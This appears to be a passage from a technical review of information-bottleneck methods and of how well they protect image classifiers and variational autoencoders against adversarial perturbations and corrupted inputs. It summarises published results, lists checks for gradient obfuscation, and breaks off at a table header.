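1. By definition, I(Z;X|X′) is the average of ln [p(z|x) / m(z|x′)]. Computing m would require an average over every clean input that could have produced x′.
2. Replace m with the posterior that the encoder gives for the perturbed copy. The average KL divergence between the clean and perturbed posteriors then equals I(Z;X|X′) plus the average divergence of m from that perturbed posterior.
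3. The added divergence cannot be negative, so I(Z;X|X′) is at most the average KL divergence between the two posteriors.

The perturbed copy's posterior therefore takes the place of the prior. For the shared part, Z′ is computed from X′, so I(Z;X′) is at least I(Z;Z′). The resulting loss is:

loss = −I(Z;Z′) + beta × symmetric KL between the two posteriors

Here "symmetric" means the average of the divergence in both directions. The KL term has a formula for Gaussian posteriors, and it also limits the change in the output. I(Z;Z′) has no such formula, so Federici and colleagues trained another network to estimate it from pairs of representations. Consistency-regularised variational autoencoders also add a divergence between the posteriors of an image and its altered copy.

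The KL term is needed as well as the mutual information term, because Z and Z′ can be fully informative about each other while using different codes. In a test on sketches and photographs of 125 kinds of object, Federici and colleagues ranked photographs by how close their features were to those of a sketch. The method scored 0.856 in mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. A version that maximised mutual information without the KL term scored 0.008, about what random ranking would score with 125 classes.

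In another experiment, they made two views of each MNIST image by shifting, rotating and distorting it slightly and corrupting 20% of its pixels. They then trained a simple classifier on the frozen features with only one labelled example per digit class.

| Method | Information about the image (nats) | Information about the digit (nats) | Accuracy with 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information only | 11.1 | 2.3 | 54.0% |
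| beta-VAE, beta = 4 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 55.9% |
| beta-VAE, beta = 8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 43.8% |
| Multi-view bottleneck, beta = 1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 97.1% |

Identifying the digit takes 2.3 nats of information. The beta-VAE with the larger beta kept about as much information in total as the multi-view method, but only a third of the beta-VAE's information concerned the digit. The pairs evidently made it possible to identify details that were safe to discard, which a general penalty could not do. However, these accuracies measure how well a classifier learns from few labels, not how accurate it is on damaged images.

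### What the choice of pairs decides

The multi-view method is safe if each view contains all the information about Y that the other contains, which Federici and colleagues call mutual redundancy. A representation that keeps everything the views share then predicts Y as well as both views together. The condition fails if the perturbation destroys information about Y. When Federici and colleagues corrupted a larger share of the pixels in MNIST, the method discarded more irrelevant information, but performance fell as corruption approached 100%.

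A milder failure occurred when the views were a photograph and its user tags. For example, one photograph in the categories clouds, sky and structures has tags that include "building" and "colors" but not "clouds" or "sky". A large beta improved accuracy when labels were scarce but slightly reduced it when all labels were available, probably because it removed information that only the photograph contained. A generator that has to reproduce fine detail faces the same risk when its training pairs include blurred images, because the blurred copies lack that detail.

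Pairs can also be too similar. If the two views are identical, I(Z;X|X′) is zero for every encoder, so the method has no basis for discarding anything. If every photograph of a cow has a green background, the background survives blur and noise, so both views contain it and the loss doesn't penalize keeping it. Removing it requires pairs with different backgrounds or a separate compression term.

Choosing a perturbation therefore also means deciding which information the task does not need. Federici and colleagues point out that if the views differ by small shifts, an optimal representation has to discard fine details of position. That loss is harmless for recognizing a digit, but a robot would need those details to grasp a cup.

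### Pairing clean and adversarial inputs

Yu, Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Learning Shared Information*, applied the multi-view loss to image classifiers under attack. At each training step, they computed an adversarial perturbation of every image and treated the result as the second view. Their loss has four terms:

loss = a × cross-entropy on the adversarial image + (1 − a) × cross-entropy on the clean image + b × symmetric KL − c × I(Z;Z′)

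The experiment used a noisy layer just before the classifier's last layer, with a = 0.5, b = 4 and c = 0.001 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The loss doesn't penalize divergence from a fixed prior, so the experiment tests explicit alignment and provides little evidence about ordinary compression.

The baselines were adversarial training, which uses only the cross-entropy on adversarial images, and TRADES and MART, which also compare the predicted class probabilities for the clean and adversarial images. The PGD attack repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss to change the pixels within a set limit. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

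| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.59% | 49.55% | 42.11% |
| TRADES | 81.83% | 53.38% | 49.54% |
| MART | 81.57% | 55.14% | 50.60% |
| Yu and colleagues | 81.87% | 55.51% | 57.40% |

Under PGD, the method scored six points higher than adversarial training but only 0.4 higher than MART. Its larger advantage under AutoAttack is doubtful. AutoAttack includes two refined versions of PGD, each run for 100 steps, so accuracy should be lower under it than under 20-step PGD. That was true for every other method, but this one scored higher under AutoAttack. Its noisy layer draws new random values each time the network runs, which can mislead attacks that rely on gradients. The AutoAttack score may therefore reflect gradient obfuscation, in which the attack misses failures that exist, and the PGD score could be too high for the same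 reason.

Yu and colleagues also trained with parts of the loss removed. With only the two cross-entropy terms, accuracy was 45.57% under PGD and 82.48% on clean images, compared with 55.51% and 81.87% for the full loss. They report that adding the KL term without the mutual information term improved robustness but somewhat reduced clean accuracy, and suggest that the KL term alone may remove information that the task needs.

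Two further results make it harder to credit the information theory for the gains. The main experiments replaced I(Z;Z′) with a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence, which is not an estimate of mutual information. Using a neural estimator of mutual information instead gave 52.18% accuracy under PGD, lower than TRADES. Moving both alignment terms from the features to the predicted class probabilities made almost no difference on ResNet-18, where accuracy under PGD was 55.09% to 55.56%, compared with 55.58% for the features in the same set of runs. On a larger network, aligning the features was better by 0.7 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from consistency training in general.

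A more direct test of alignment is an attack that changes an image slightly so that its features move towards those of a different image. With the largest permitted change, the method of Yu and colleagues classified 59.20% of images correctly, compared with 57.13% for MART and 49.48% for adversarial training.

### Penalising sensitivity without pairs

Pensia and colleagues proposed a third approach, which needs no perturbed copies. They penalise the Fisher information of the representation, a measure of how quickly the posterior changes as the input changes. At an input x it is:

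Phi(x) = average over z of ‖gradient of ln p(z|x) with respect to x‖²

The penalty is the average of Phi(x) over the training inputs. Developers can add it to the usual bottleneck objective:

maximise I(Z;Y) − gamma × I(Z;X) − beta × Phi

Suppose an encoder maps a single number x to z = w × x + noise, where the noise has standard deviation sigma. Its Fisher information, Phi, is w²/sigma², so the penalty favours small weights and large noise. If w = 5, changing x by 0.1 moves the mean of z by 0.5, as in the earlier example. Phi is then 2,500 at sigma = 0.1 and 100 at sigma = 0.5.

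For a small perturbation of length epsilon in any direction, the KL divergence between the two posteriors is at most about (epsilon²/2) × Phi(x). With epsilon = 0.1, this gives the same 12.5 and 0.5 nats as before. Pensia and colleagues state this as an equality, but their proof supports only an upper bound when the input has several dimensions, because the encoder may be sensitive to changes in some directions and not others.

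They use this relation to prove a guarantee for a classifier that takes a majority vote over many draws of z. Let the margin be the gap between the probabilities of its most likely and second most likely answers. For any positive number eta, the share of inputs whose answer stays the same under every perturbation up to length epsilon is at least:

share of inputs with a margin above √eta − epsilon² × Phi / eta

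This ignores a remainder that shrinks to zero faster than epsilon². If 95% of inputs have a margin above 0.5, then eta = 0.25, and with epsilon = 0.1 and Phi = 10 the guarantee covers at least 55% of inputs. With Phi = 100, the subtracted term is 4, so the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

Pensia and colleagues also prove that a limit on Phi implies a limit on I(Z;X), so a representation that changes slowly with the input must be compressed. The tenth-digit example shows that the reverse is false. They conclude that developers can drop the separate compression term, and doing so caused no notable harm in their experiments.

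One of those experiments shows how the penalty changes which features a classifier uses. The two classes were clouds of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a variance of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.2 along the second. The most accurate classifier on clean data relies almost entirely on the less noisy second coordinate, so an attacker can defeat it by moving points a short way along that coordinate. A stronger Fisher penalty made the classifier use both coordinates more equally. As the penalty increased, accuracy under large perturbations first rose and then fell towards 50%, as noise obscured the remaining signal.

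The results on MNIST followed a similar pattern. Without the penalty, a small multilayer network classified only 2.6% of digits correctly under a one-step gradient attack. As the penalty increased, accuracy under attack rose and then declined, while clean accuracy fell. The attack used predictions averaged over 12 draws of z to get a reliable gradient. The paper reports that stronger attacks still defeated the classifier. The method also takes a lot of computation for large inputs, because training has to differentiate the encoder with respect to every pixel and then differentiate the result with respect to the weights.

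### Collapse

A constant representation, like the one in the four-bit example, minimises every alignment penalty described here. It gives clean and perturbed inputs the same posterior, so the KL divergence between their posteriors and the Fisher information are both zero. Only a term that rewards information, such as I(Z;Y) or I(Z;Z′), discourages this solution.

Early in training, the network that estimates I(Z;Z′) in the multi-view method gives the encoder little useful guidance because it starts from random weights. Federici and colleagues found that the encoder collapsed to a fixed representation if beta was large from the start. In the sketch experiment, they kept beta at 0.0001 for the first 10,000 steps and raised it to 1 over the next 250,000. Yu and colleagues saw the same collapse and also increased the weight of their KL term gradually.

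A representation can also collapse partially. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the bottleneck problem has an exact solution, which Zaidi and colleagues describe. The encoder keeps a set of independent directions in the input and drops each one when beta, the weight on compression, reaches a critical value. That value is the share of the direction's variance that Y explains. Suppose Y explains 60% of the variance in one direction and 20% in another. The encoder keeps both at beta = 0.1. At beta = 0.3 it keeps only the first, even though the second is also informative about Y. At beta = 0.7 it keeps neither, and Z is pure noise.

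A small distance between clean and perturbed features therefore shows good alignment only if the distance between different inputs is much larger. Suppose the means for a photograph and its blurred copy are 0.1 apart. The encoder has aligned them well if different photographs are typically 5 apart, but the features have collapsed if different photographs are also 0.1 apart.

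## Does a bottleneck protect classifiers from deliberate attack?

The claim that an information bottleneck improves robustness first came from work on image classifiers, which is also where researchers have tested it most severely. A classifier is easier to test than a generator because its answer is either right or wrong, so an attacker can tell whether a change to the image has worked. Adversarial attack is also a harder test of compression than blur or grain, which may happen to miss the features a model relies on. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for any detail that the encoder should have discarded but didn't.

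### The early results

In 2016, Alemi and colleagues attacked their MNIST classifiers in two ways. The fast gradient sign attack moves every pixel by the same amount, epsilon, in whichever direction raises the loss:

attacked image = image + epsilon × sign(gradient of the loss)

An ordinary network classified about 5% of the attacked digits correctly at epsilon = 0.35 and about 1% at 0.5. A network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, classified about 16% and 5% correctly. The bottleneck classifiers did better than both, although their training included no attacked images, and their advantage grew with beta. All the networks scored above 98.4% on clean digits.

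The second attack, designed by Carlini and Wagner, uses an optimiser to find the smallest change that alters the answer. It defeated the ordinary and dropout networks on every image, while the bottleneck classifiers resisted some attacks over a broad range of beta. They were surprisingly robust even when beta was almost zero and the penalty compressed nothing, so at least some of the protection did not come from compression. Alemi and colleagues attributed this robustness to the classifier's approximately quadratic form, which can resist perturbations better than a linear one.

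On ImageNet, the attacker tried to make the network label 30 photographs as "soccer ball". This always worked against the networks without a bottleneck, but it worked only 17 times against a bottleneck network with beta = 0.01. In the other 13 cases, the bottleneck network still gave a wrong answer, but not the one the attacker wanted. The attacker also had to change the images more. The average length of the change was 43.27, compared with 14.43 for the original network, and the changes were often visible.

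Fischer and Alemi made a stronger claim in 2020, in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*. They trained networks with the conditional entropy bottleneck on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. A network without a bottleneck scored 8%. Many of the bottleneck networks outperformed a well-known adversarially trained network, even though it had been trained to resist this attack. Under a second version of PGD, which limits the total length of the change, the bottleneck networks scored over 80%, the network without a bottleneck 66% and the adversarially trained one 45.7%. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy to 87.3%, while the bottleneck networks scored between 93.9% and 95.1%. If these figures were right, compression gave more protection than adversarial training while barely reducing clean accuracy.

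In the same paper, Fischer and Alemi report that they had removed batch normalisation, a standard operation that rescales features during training. When they left it in, the bottleneck networks rarely scored above 10% under the per-pixel attack. This is a reason for caution, because it would be odd for a defence that works by discarding information to depend so heavily on whether the network uses batch normalisation.

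### What stronger attacks found

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) retested both kinds of bottleneck in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Their co-author Alemi had worked on both earlier papers.

They began with the one-step attack on MNIST and again found large gains over an ordinary network, but the result at epsilon = 0.5 overstated the bottleneck classifiers' robustness. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with that epsilon can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier should do better than the 10% expected from guessing. The bottleneck classifiers scored more than 10%, so the attack had missed changes that would have fooled them.

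Korshunova and colleagues then ran 40 steps of PGD with epsilon = 0.2, starting from several random points near each image. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of these runs fools the classifier. As they added restarts, the accuracy of the bottleneck classifiers fell to zero. At epsilon = 0.1, restarts made them less accurate than the undefended network.

Restarts matter because a single failed run is weak evidence that no successful attack exists. If each run has a 5% chance of finding one, a single run makes the classifier look 95% robust, but 100 independent runs have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one.

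The CIFAR-10 results followed a similar course. Under 20-step PGD with a single start, some ordinary networks with no defence at all outperformed the adversarially trained network, which had a reported accuracy of 45.8%. Since undefended networks are known to be easy to fool, this result cast doubt on the attack. Korshunova and colleagues replaced it with a sequence of three stronger ones:

1. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, ran for 100 steps from 5 starting points and tried to raise the cross-entropy loss.
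2. AutoPGD ran again with the same settings but used a loss based on the differences between the scores for each class.
3. MultiTargeted, which aims at the wrong classes one at a time, ran for 200 steps from 10 starting points.

The undefended networks now scored zero. The conditional bottleneck networks' scores varied widely with the random seed that set their initial weights, and the best reached 15.8%. These scores exclude the runs in which training collapsed to chance accuracy, mostly those with the strongest compression. The remaining networks all scored above 90% on clean images.

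Korshunova and colleagues called their experiments "inconclusive" on whether a bottleneck gives any advantage over an undefended network. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks did significantly better than the baseline under the strongest attack, but nobody could explain why one seed produced a more robust network than another. The bottleneck compares much less favourably with adversarial training. In later tests by other researchers, a similar small network with standard adversarial training kept 47.73% accuracy under AutoAttack.

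### How gradient obfuscation works

Gradient obfuscation can defeat PGD because PGD uses the gradient to choose each step. If the loss is nearly flat or erratic around the image, the gradient is a poor guide, and PGD can stop at a correctly classified image even though a misclassified one lies within its permitted range.

A classifier can produce a flat loss by being extremely confident. Suppose it has two classes and the correct one leads by a margin m. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to m has size 1 / (1 + e^m), which is 0.12 at m = 2 and about 0.000000002 at m = 20. At m = 20, 32-bit arithmetic also rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, so the computed gradient can be exactly zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still follow a small gradient but not a zero one. An attack that tries to reduce m itself avoids this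 problem because the slope of m with respect to m is always 1, so testers should try more than one loss.

Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss around test images for their best network, which scored 15.8%. They changed each image in two directions, one towards the worst attack they had found and one random. The loss surfaces were much flatter than the smooth, sloping surfaces typical of adversarially trained networks. The bottleneck loss does not penalise mistakes on perturbed images, so training can put the boundary between two classes close to an image. The plots suggested that the network might be robust only to much smaller changes than the attacks allowed.

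Random noise in the representation can also mislead an attacker, but it does not explain the 2020 results, because Fischer and Alemi removed the noise at test time by using only the mean of each posterior. A bottleneck can therefore obscure gradients even when the tested network is deterministic.

### A bottleneck that kept the fragile feature

Obfuscation explains why weak attacks failed, but not why the networks were fragile in the first place. Korshunova and colleagues examined this with an artificial task in which the right answer was obvious. The label was +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input had two features:

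| Feature | When the label is +1 | When the label is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Uniform between 0 and 10 | Uniform between −10 and 0 |
| Second | Between 0 and 1 in 90% of cases, otherwise between −1 and 0 | Between −1 and 0 in 90% of cases, otherwise between 0 and 1 |

The sign of the first feature always gives the label, so one bit is enough to predict it. The sign of the second feature is right only 90% of the time and carries about 0.53 bits about the label, all redundant with the first. The first feature is also harder to attack, because an attacker usually has to move it several units to change its sign. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature.

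The trained bottleneck classifier used both features, so an attacker could fool it by adding 1 to the second feature or subtracting 1 from it, depending on the label. Korshunova and colleagues did not identify the cause, but suggested it might be the training algorithm, the approximate form of the objective or the competition between the objective's two terms. The result is troubling because the task avoids the usual difficulties. The robust feature was also the most informative one, and the data were unlimited.

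In a second artificial task, one feature gave the correct label 95% of the time and 100 others were each weakly related to the label. The bottleneck classifier was more robust than an ordinary linear one when it sampled noise at test time, but not when it used the mean.

### Adding a bottleneck to adversarial training

Later researchers mostly combined the bottleneck with adversarial training and stopped presenting it as a replacement. Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, added two terms to the usual loss. One penalises dependence between the input and the features of chosen layers, and the other rewards dependence between those features and the label. Both use a kernel-based measure of dependence instead of mutual information. The method also removes the 5% of feature channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label.

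IB-RAR raised the accuracy of a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 by an average of 3.07 points across five attacks when combined with three forms of adversarial training. Under PGD alone, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with standard adversarial training and 0.2 with TRADES, but fell by 0.3 with MART. The largest gains came on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where accuracy under PGD rose from 12.30% to 23.44% with MART. But these baselines were weak. Other researchers reached 29.27% under PGD on the same dataset with standard adversarial training and a smaller network.

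Xu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. It uses the full training loss, including the two dependence terms, instead of only the cross-entropy loss. The table gives VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Tailored attack, 10 steps | Tailored attack, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-RAR without adversarial training | 35.86% | 31.37% | 15.38% | 22.64% |
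| Adversarial training | 42.26% | 42.01% | 45.06% | 44.71% |
| Both | 45.03% | 44.60% | 45.97% | 45.60% |

Without adversarial training, the tailored attack more than halved the original score. Its 100-step version was weaker than its 10-step version, although a longer attack should normally do at least as well. The attack had probably not found the most damaging changes, so even 15.38% is best read as an upper limit on accuracy under attack. Against the combined method, the tailored attack was weaker than ordinary PGD, so it did not test the defence any further. That leaves the combined method with a gain of 2.6 points under 100-step PGD. The five attacks in the main comparison did not include AutoAttack, and one of them, a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, hardly affected the ResNet-18 networks, whose accuracy was 74.09% under attack and 75.05% on clean images.

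### Learning from a robust teacher

Another approach, from 2023, changes the reference distribution. Kuang, Liu and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, argue that a class label is too crude a reference because it assigns the same distribution to every picture of a cat. They use the features of a "teacher" network that has already undergone adversarial training. The student network learns to match these features for each image and also learns from the teacher's class probabilities.

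With the noise level fixed, the KL penalty reduces to the squared distance between the student's features and the teacher's, and the final loss involves no random sampling. In practice, the compression term trains the student to copy features from a robust network, and it is unclear how much the term compresses.

Kuang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used AutoAttack. Their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 also include the conditional entropy bottleneck with adversarial training.

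| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.97% | 47.73% |
| Conditional entropy bottleneck with adversarial training | 82.87% | 48.87% |
| TRADES | 83.74% | 49.58% |
| RSLAD (robust teacher's class probabilities) | 83.38% | 51.52% |
| Bottleneck distillation with adversarial training | 83.17% | 52.11% |

The conditional bottleneck added about one point to standard adversarial training. Without adversarial training, it scored zero under AutoAttack. Bottleneck distillation still reached 25.49% when the student was trained without adversarial examples, but its teacher had been trained on many, so this is not evidence that compression alone works.

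In further tests, most of the benefit came from the teacher's class probabilities rather than its features. Replacing the probabilities with the true labels reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.11% to 48.35%. Removing the feature matching, which corresponds to the compression term, reduced it only to 51.48%.

Kuang and colleagues also tried attacks that do not need the student's gradients. One transferred adversarial images from another network, and others queried the student repeatedly. All were less effective than AutoAttack, as expected if the gradients are useful to an attacker. This makes gradient obfuscation less likely, although the main experiments do not include an attack designed for the method.

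### Keeping every signal that predicts the label

In *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, also from 2023, Jeong, Yu and colleagues argue that a minimal representation may rely on one convenient signal and fail when damage to the image removes it. Their nuisance-extended bottleneck is meant to keep in Z every signal in the image that is correlated with the label, so that others remain when one is lost.

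The method adds a second representation, the nuisance code, and trains the pair to meet three further conditions:

1. A decoder must be able to rebuild the image from Z and the nuisance code together.
2. The nuisance code must not help predict the label.
3. Z and the nuisance code must be independent.

In the example of cows and camels, an ordinary bottleneck can drop the background colour once it has the animal's shape. Here the decoder needs the background to rebuild the image, but the nuisance code cannot hold the part that predicts the label, so Z must keep that part as well as the shape. Jeong and colleagues prove that Z loses no information about the label on damaged images if the conditions also hold for them. But training enforces the conditions only on the training data, so the proof does not guarantee robustness to new kinds of damage.

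For adversarial robustness, Jeong and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If the answer is consistent enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image up to a certain length can alter it. At a length of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, their method gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 56.8% of images, compared with 39.6% for an ordinary variational bottleneck.

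Gradient obfuscation cannot inflate this kind of guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on an attack failing. But the guarantee covers only small changes. Shifting all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74, about 17 times the permitted length. The guarantee also depends on how consistently the network classifies images with random noise, so the result may largely reflect better handling of natural corruption.

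The method did improve that. The table gives average error rates on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where lower is better.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| Variational bottleneck | 15.2% | 42.2% |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck | 12.3% | 35.8% |
| PixMix (mixes patterns into training images) | 10.3% | 32.0% |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck with PixMix | 8.1% | 28.8% |

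The ordinary bottleneck made little difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly increased errors on CIFAR-100. PixMix on its own did better than either bottleneck, but adding the nuisance-extended method to it reduced errors further. Fischer and Alemi had more encouraging results on ImageNet in 2020, where the conditional bottleneck reduced the average error on corrupted images from 51.3% to 47.8% for a large ResNet-152 network already trained with data augmentation. These corruptions are fixed in advance and do not use the network's gradients, so the criticism of the attack experiments does not apply to this evidence.

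### Wrong labels

All of these methods assume that the training labels are correct. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, point out that the prediction term rewards information about whatever labels the model receives. If some labels are wrong, the objective trains Z to preserve the errors. Compression removes noise from the input but cannot detect noise in the labels.

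When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong in a systematic way, a variational bottleneck at beta = 0.01 scored 73.80% and an ordinary ResNet-34 scored 77.78%. When 50% were wrong at random, the bottleneck scored 10.0% and the ResNet-34 scored 79.4%.

The second result needs a different explanation from the first. Guessing would also score 10.0%, so the network had evidently collapsed and lost the correct information as well as the errors. Random label errors make collapse more likely because they reduce the reward for keeping information. If half the labels are replaced by random draws from the ten classes, the labels carry only about 0.63 nats of information about the image, compared with 2.3 when all are correct. The compression penalty stays the same, so a value of beta that works on clean labels may be too large for noisy ones.

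Huang and colleagues propose two encoders, one for information about correct labels and one for information about errors. After a short period of ordinary training, the method selects examples whose labels look clearly right or clearly wrong and uses them to train each encoder for its role. It then trains on the full objective, which includes a term that penalizes information shared between the two encoders. Selecting the examples is difficult because the model has to identify wrong labels before it has learned the task well. The same problem can affect generators, since an inaccurate caption or a poor reference answer also becomes part of the target.

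### Checks for a credible test

Korshunova and colleagues conclude that any claim about a bottleneck's robustness should include basic checks for gradient obfuscation. Their experiments and the later ones suggest the following tests:

1. Increase the permitted change until it can erase the image. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, and if it doesn't, the attack is missing failures.
2. Add steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling. A longer attack that does worse than a shorter one has not found the worst changes.
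3. Attack with several losses, including one based on the margin between classes, and use a standard collection such as AutoAttack.
4. Design an attack for the defence itself, and confirm that it is at least as strong as the standard attacks. If the network samples noise, the attacker should average gradients over many draws. Testers should also report accuracy with the noise removed.
5. Try attacks that use no gradients. If they succeed more often than attacks with full access to the network, its gradients are misleading.
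6. Run the same attacks on an undefended network. If it scores well, the attacks are too weak to show anything about the defence.
7. Train several networks with different random seeds and report the full range of scores, including runs that collapsed.
8. Repeat the test with beta = 0 and everything else unchanged. Any robustness that remains comes from the architecture or the noise and not from compression. Where the method also uses adversarial examples or a robust teacher, the comparison network needs them too.

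## Does it make variational autoencoders harder to mislead?

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the answer from right to wrong. A variational autoencoder returns an image, and almost any change to the input alters that image slightly, so researchers count an attack as successful when a small change to the input makes the decoder produce a substantially different image. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) added a distortion to a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and an ordinary variational autoencoder returned a face much like that of the magazine editor Anna Wintour.

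The failure matters beyond the image because compression systems, anomaly detectors and some learning agents use an autoencoder's codes. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly use small images, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about current image generators.

Willetts and colleagues argue that an autoencoder is vulnerable if small changes to the image move the posterior a long way, and if small changes to the code greatly alter the decoder's output. An encoder with almost no noise allows both, because the loss then requires only that each training image can be rebuilt from its own code. The model can therefore behave like a lookup table in which neighbouring codes stand for unrelated images. With more noise, the decoder receives codes scattered around mu and has to produce nearly the same image for all of them. A heavier compression penalty widens the posteriors,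 which is the main reason to expect a larger beta to help.

### Two attacks and several ways to score them

The latent-space attack starts with a target image. The attacker looks for a perturbation d of the input x that minimises:

KL(posterior for x + d ‖ posterior for the target) + lambda × length of d

Here lambda sets how strongly the attacker prefers small changes. The maximum-damage attack has no target and looks for the perturbation d, within a fixed length limit, that moves the reconstruction as far as possible from the original one.

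Researchers have scored these attacks by the attacker's final loss, the likelihood of the original or target image given the attacked code, the visual similarity of the reconstructions, and the accuracy of a classifier applied to the codes. These scores can disagree. The same shift in mu gives a smaller KL divergence when sigma is larger, but a decoder given mu without noise gets the same change in input either way. A score in nats can therefore change with the width of the posteriors even if the attack does the same damage to the picture.

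### Total correlation and the Seatbelt-VAE

Willetts and colleagues did not simply raise beta, because a larger beta blurs the reconstructions. They penalised total correlation, which measures how far the dimensions of the code are from being independent:

total correlation = KL(average posterior ‖ product of its separate dimensions)

For a single layer of codes, the ordinary KL penalty is the sum of I(Z;X), the total correlation, and a term for the mismatch between each dimension and the prior. The method raises the weight on the total correlation and leaves the weight on I(Z;X) at 1. It is therefore only an indirect test of compression, although the heavier penalty did widen the posteriors on CelebA.

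On images of simple shapes, chairs and computer-generated faces, the attacker's final loss rose as the weight on total correlation increased above 1. In many cases it fell again at very large weights, where rebuilding the input well counts for less in the objective. In the Jackman example, the penalised model did not produce Wintour's face, but it did not produce a good likeness of Jackman either.

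To get both, Willetts and colleagues added more layers of codes. They first tried a simple chain in which the decoder read only the lowest layer. The penalty gave little protection in that design, probably because an attacker needed to control only that layer. In their Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder reads every layer, and the penalty applies to the total correlation of the top one. The attack on the Jackman portrait failed against this model, and the output still looked like him.

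They ran 500 attacks of each kind on each model, using 10 pairs of images and 50 values of lambda. At the largest weights, the attacker's loss for the Seatbelt-VAE grew by a factor of about ten million on the chairs and faces. The negative log-likelihood of the target image, which is also higher when an attack fails, only doubled. The doubling is a better guide to the size of the effect, because KL divergence has no upper limit and can keep growing long after two posteriors are easy to tell apart. The average also includes very large values of lambda, at which an attacker has little reason to change the image.

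Another test used classifiers that take the codes as input. The attacker chose a target image with a different label and tried to match its code. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Model | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| Total-correlation penalty | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
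| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

The Seatbelt-VAE kept the most accuracy under attack on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was nine points below the ordinary model's, so part of its smaller loss reflects a lower starting point. The attacks used lambda = 1 for every model rather than a fixed limit on the perturbation's length, so they may have changed the images by different amounts.

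### The dispute over beta

Camuto and colleagues tested beta itself, and first had to define robustness for a model whose output varies from draw to draw. They call a model r-robust to a perturbation if the perturbed input's reconstruction is more likely than not to fall within a distance r of the original reconstruction, the one the decoder produces from mu without noise. The margin for an image is the largest length such that every shorter perturbation meets this condition. They prove that, for small perturbations:

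margin ≥ smallest sigma × Φ⁻¹(p) / J

J measures how sensitive mu is to all the pixels together. The chance that a clean reconstruction stays within r despite the encoder's own noise is p, and Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. The table shows the bound if J = 2.

| Smallest sigma | p | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

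More noise widens the margin until the noise starts to degrade the reconstruction. If p falls below one half, Φ⁻¹(p) is negative and the model is not r-robust even on a clean image.

Camuto and colleagues also derive that the posterior a given beta favours is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood raised to the power 1/beta. At beta = 10, the log-likelihood of the image has a tenth of its usual weight, so the posterior stays closer to the broad prior. They expected a larger beta to reduce J as well.

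Their MNIST experiments agreed with both predictions. As beta rose from 0.1 to 1 to 10, sigma increased, J fell and the margins grew. The original digit also remained more likely under a maximum-damage attack. They separately trained models with a constant of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to sigma. The margins grew with the constant, which is evidence that the noise itself contributed to the protection. But when beta was too large, the models could no longer rebuild clean digits.

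Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, reached a less favourable conclusion using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained models with beta between 0.5 and 10 and attacked 50 images, with 10 targets for each. The encoder became more robust as beta rose, as measured by the symmetric KL divergence between the posteriors of the clean and attacked images. But by a structural similarity index, which compares two pictures at several scales, the reconstructions of the attacked images were still closer to the target's reconstruction than to the original's, even though the attacked inputs still looked like the originals. Attacks without a target also succeeded at large values of beta.

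In the same models, compression removed most of the information in the code. The average KL penalty fell from 15.1 nats at beta = 1 to 3.9 at beta = 10, while the negative log-likelihood of test images worsened from 233.9 to 250.6. A code limited to 3.9 nats can identify one of about 50 equally likely pictures, which leaves little room for detail, but an attacker can still change which of those pictures the decoder produces.

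Kuzina and colleagues then attacked NVAE, a deep hierarchical autoencoder that was among the best image generators of its kind at the time. They tried to match the target's codes in different numbers of the top layers. The 45 attacked CelebA images stayed almost identical to the originals, with average similarities between 0.97 and 0.99. The table gives the average effect on the codes and outputs.

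| Top layers attacked | Symmetric KL from original | Output similarity to target's output | Output similarity to original's output |
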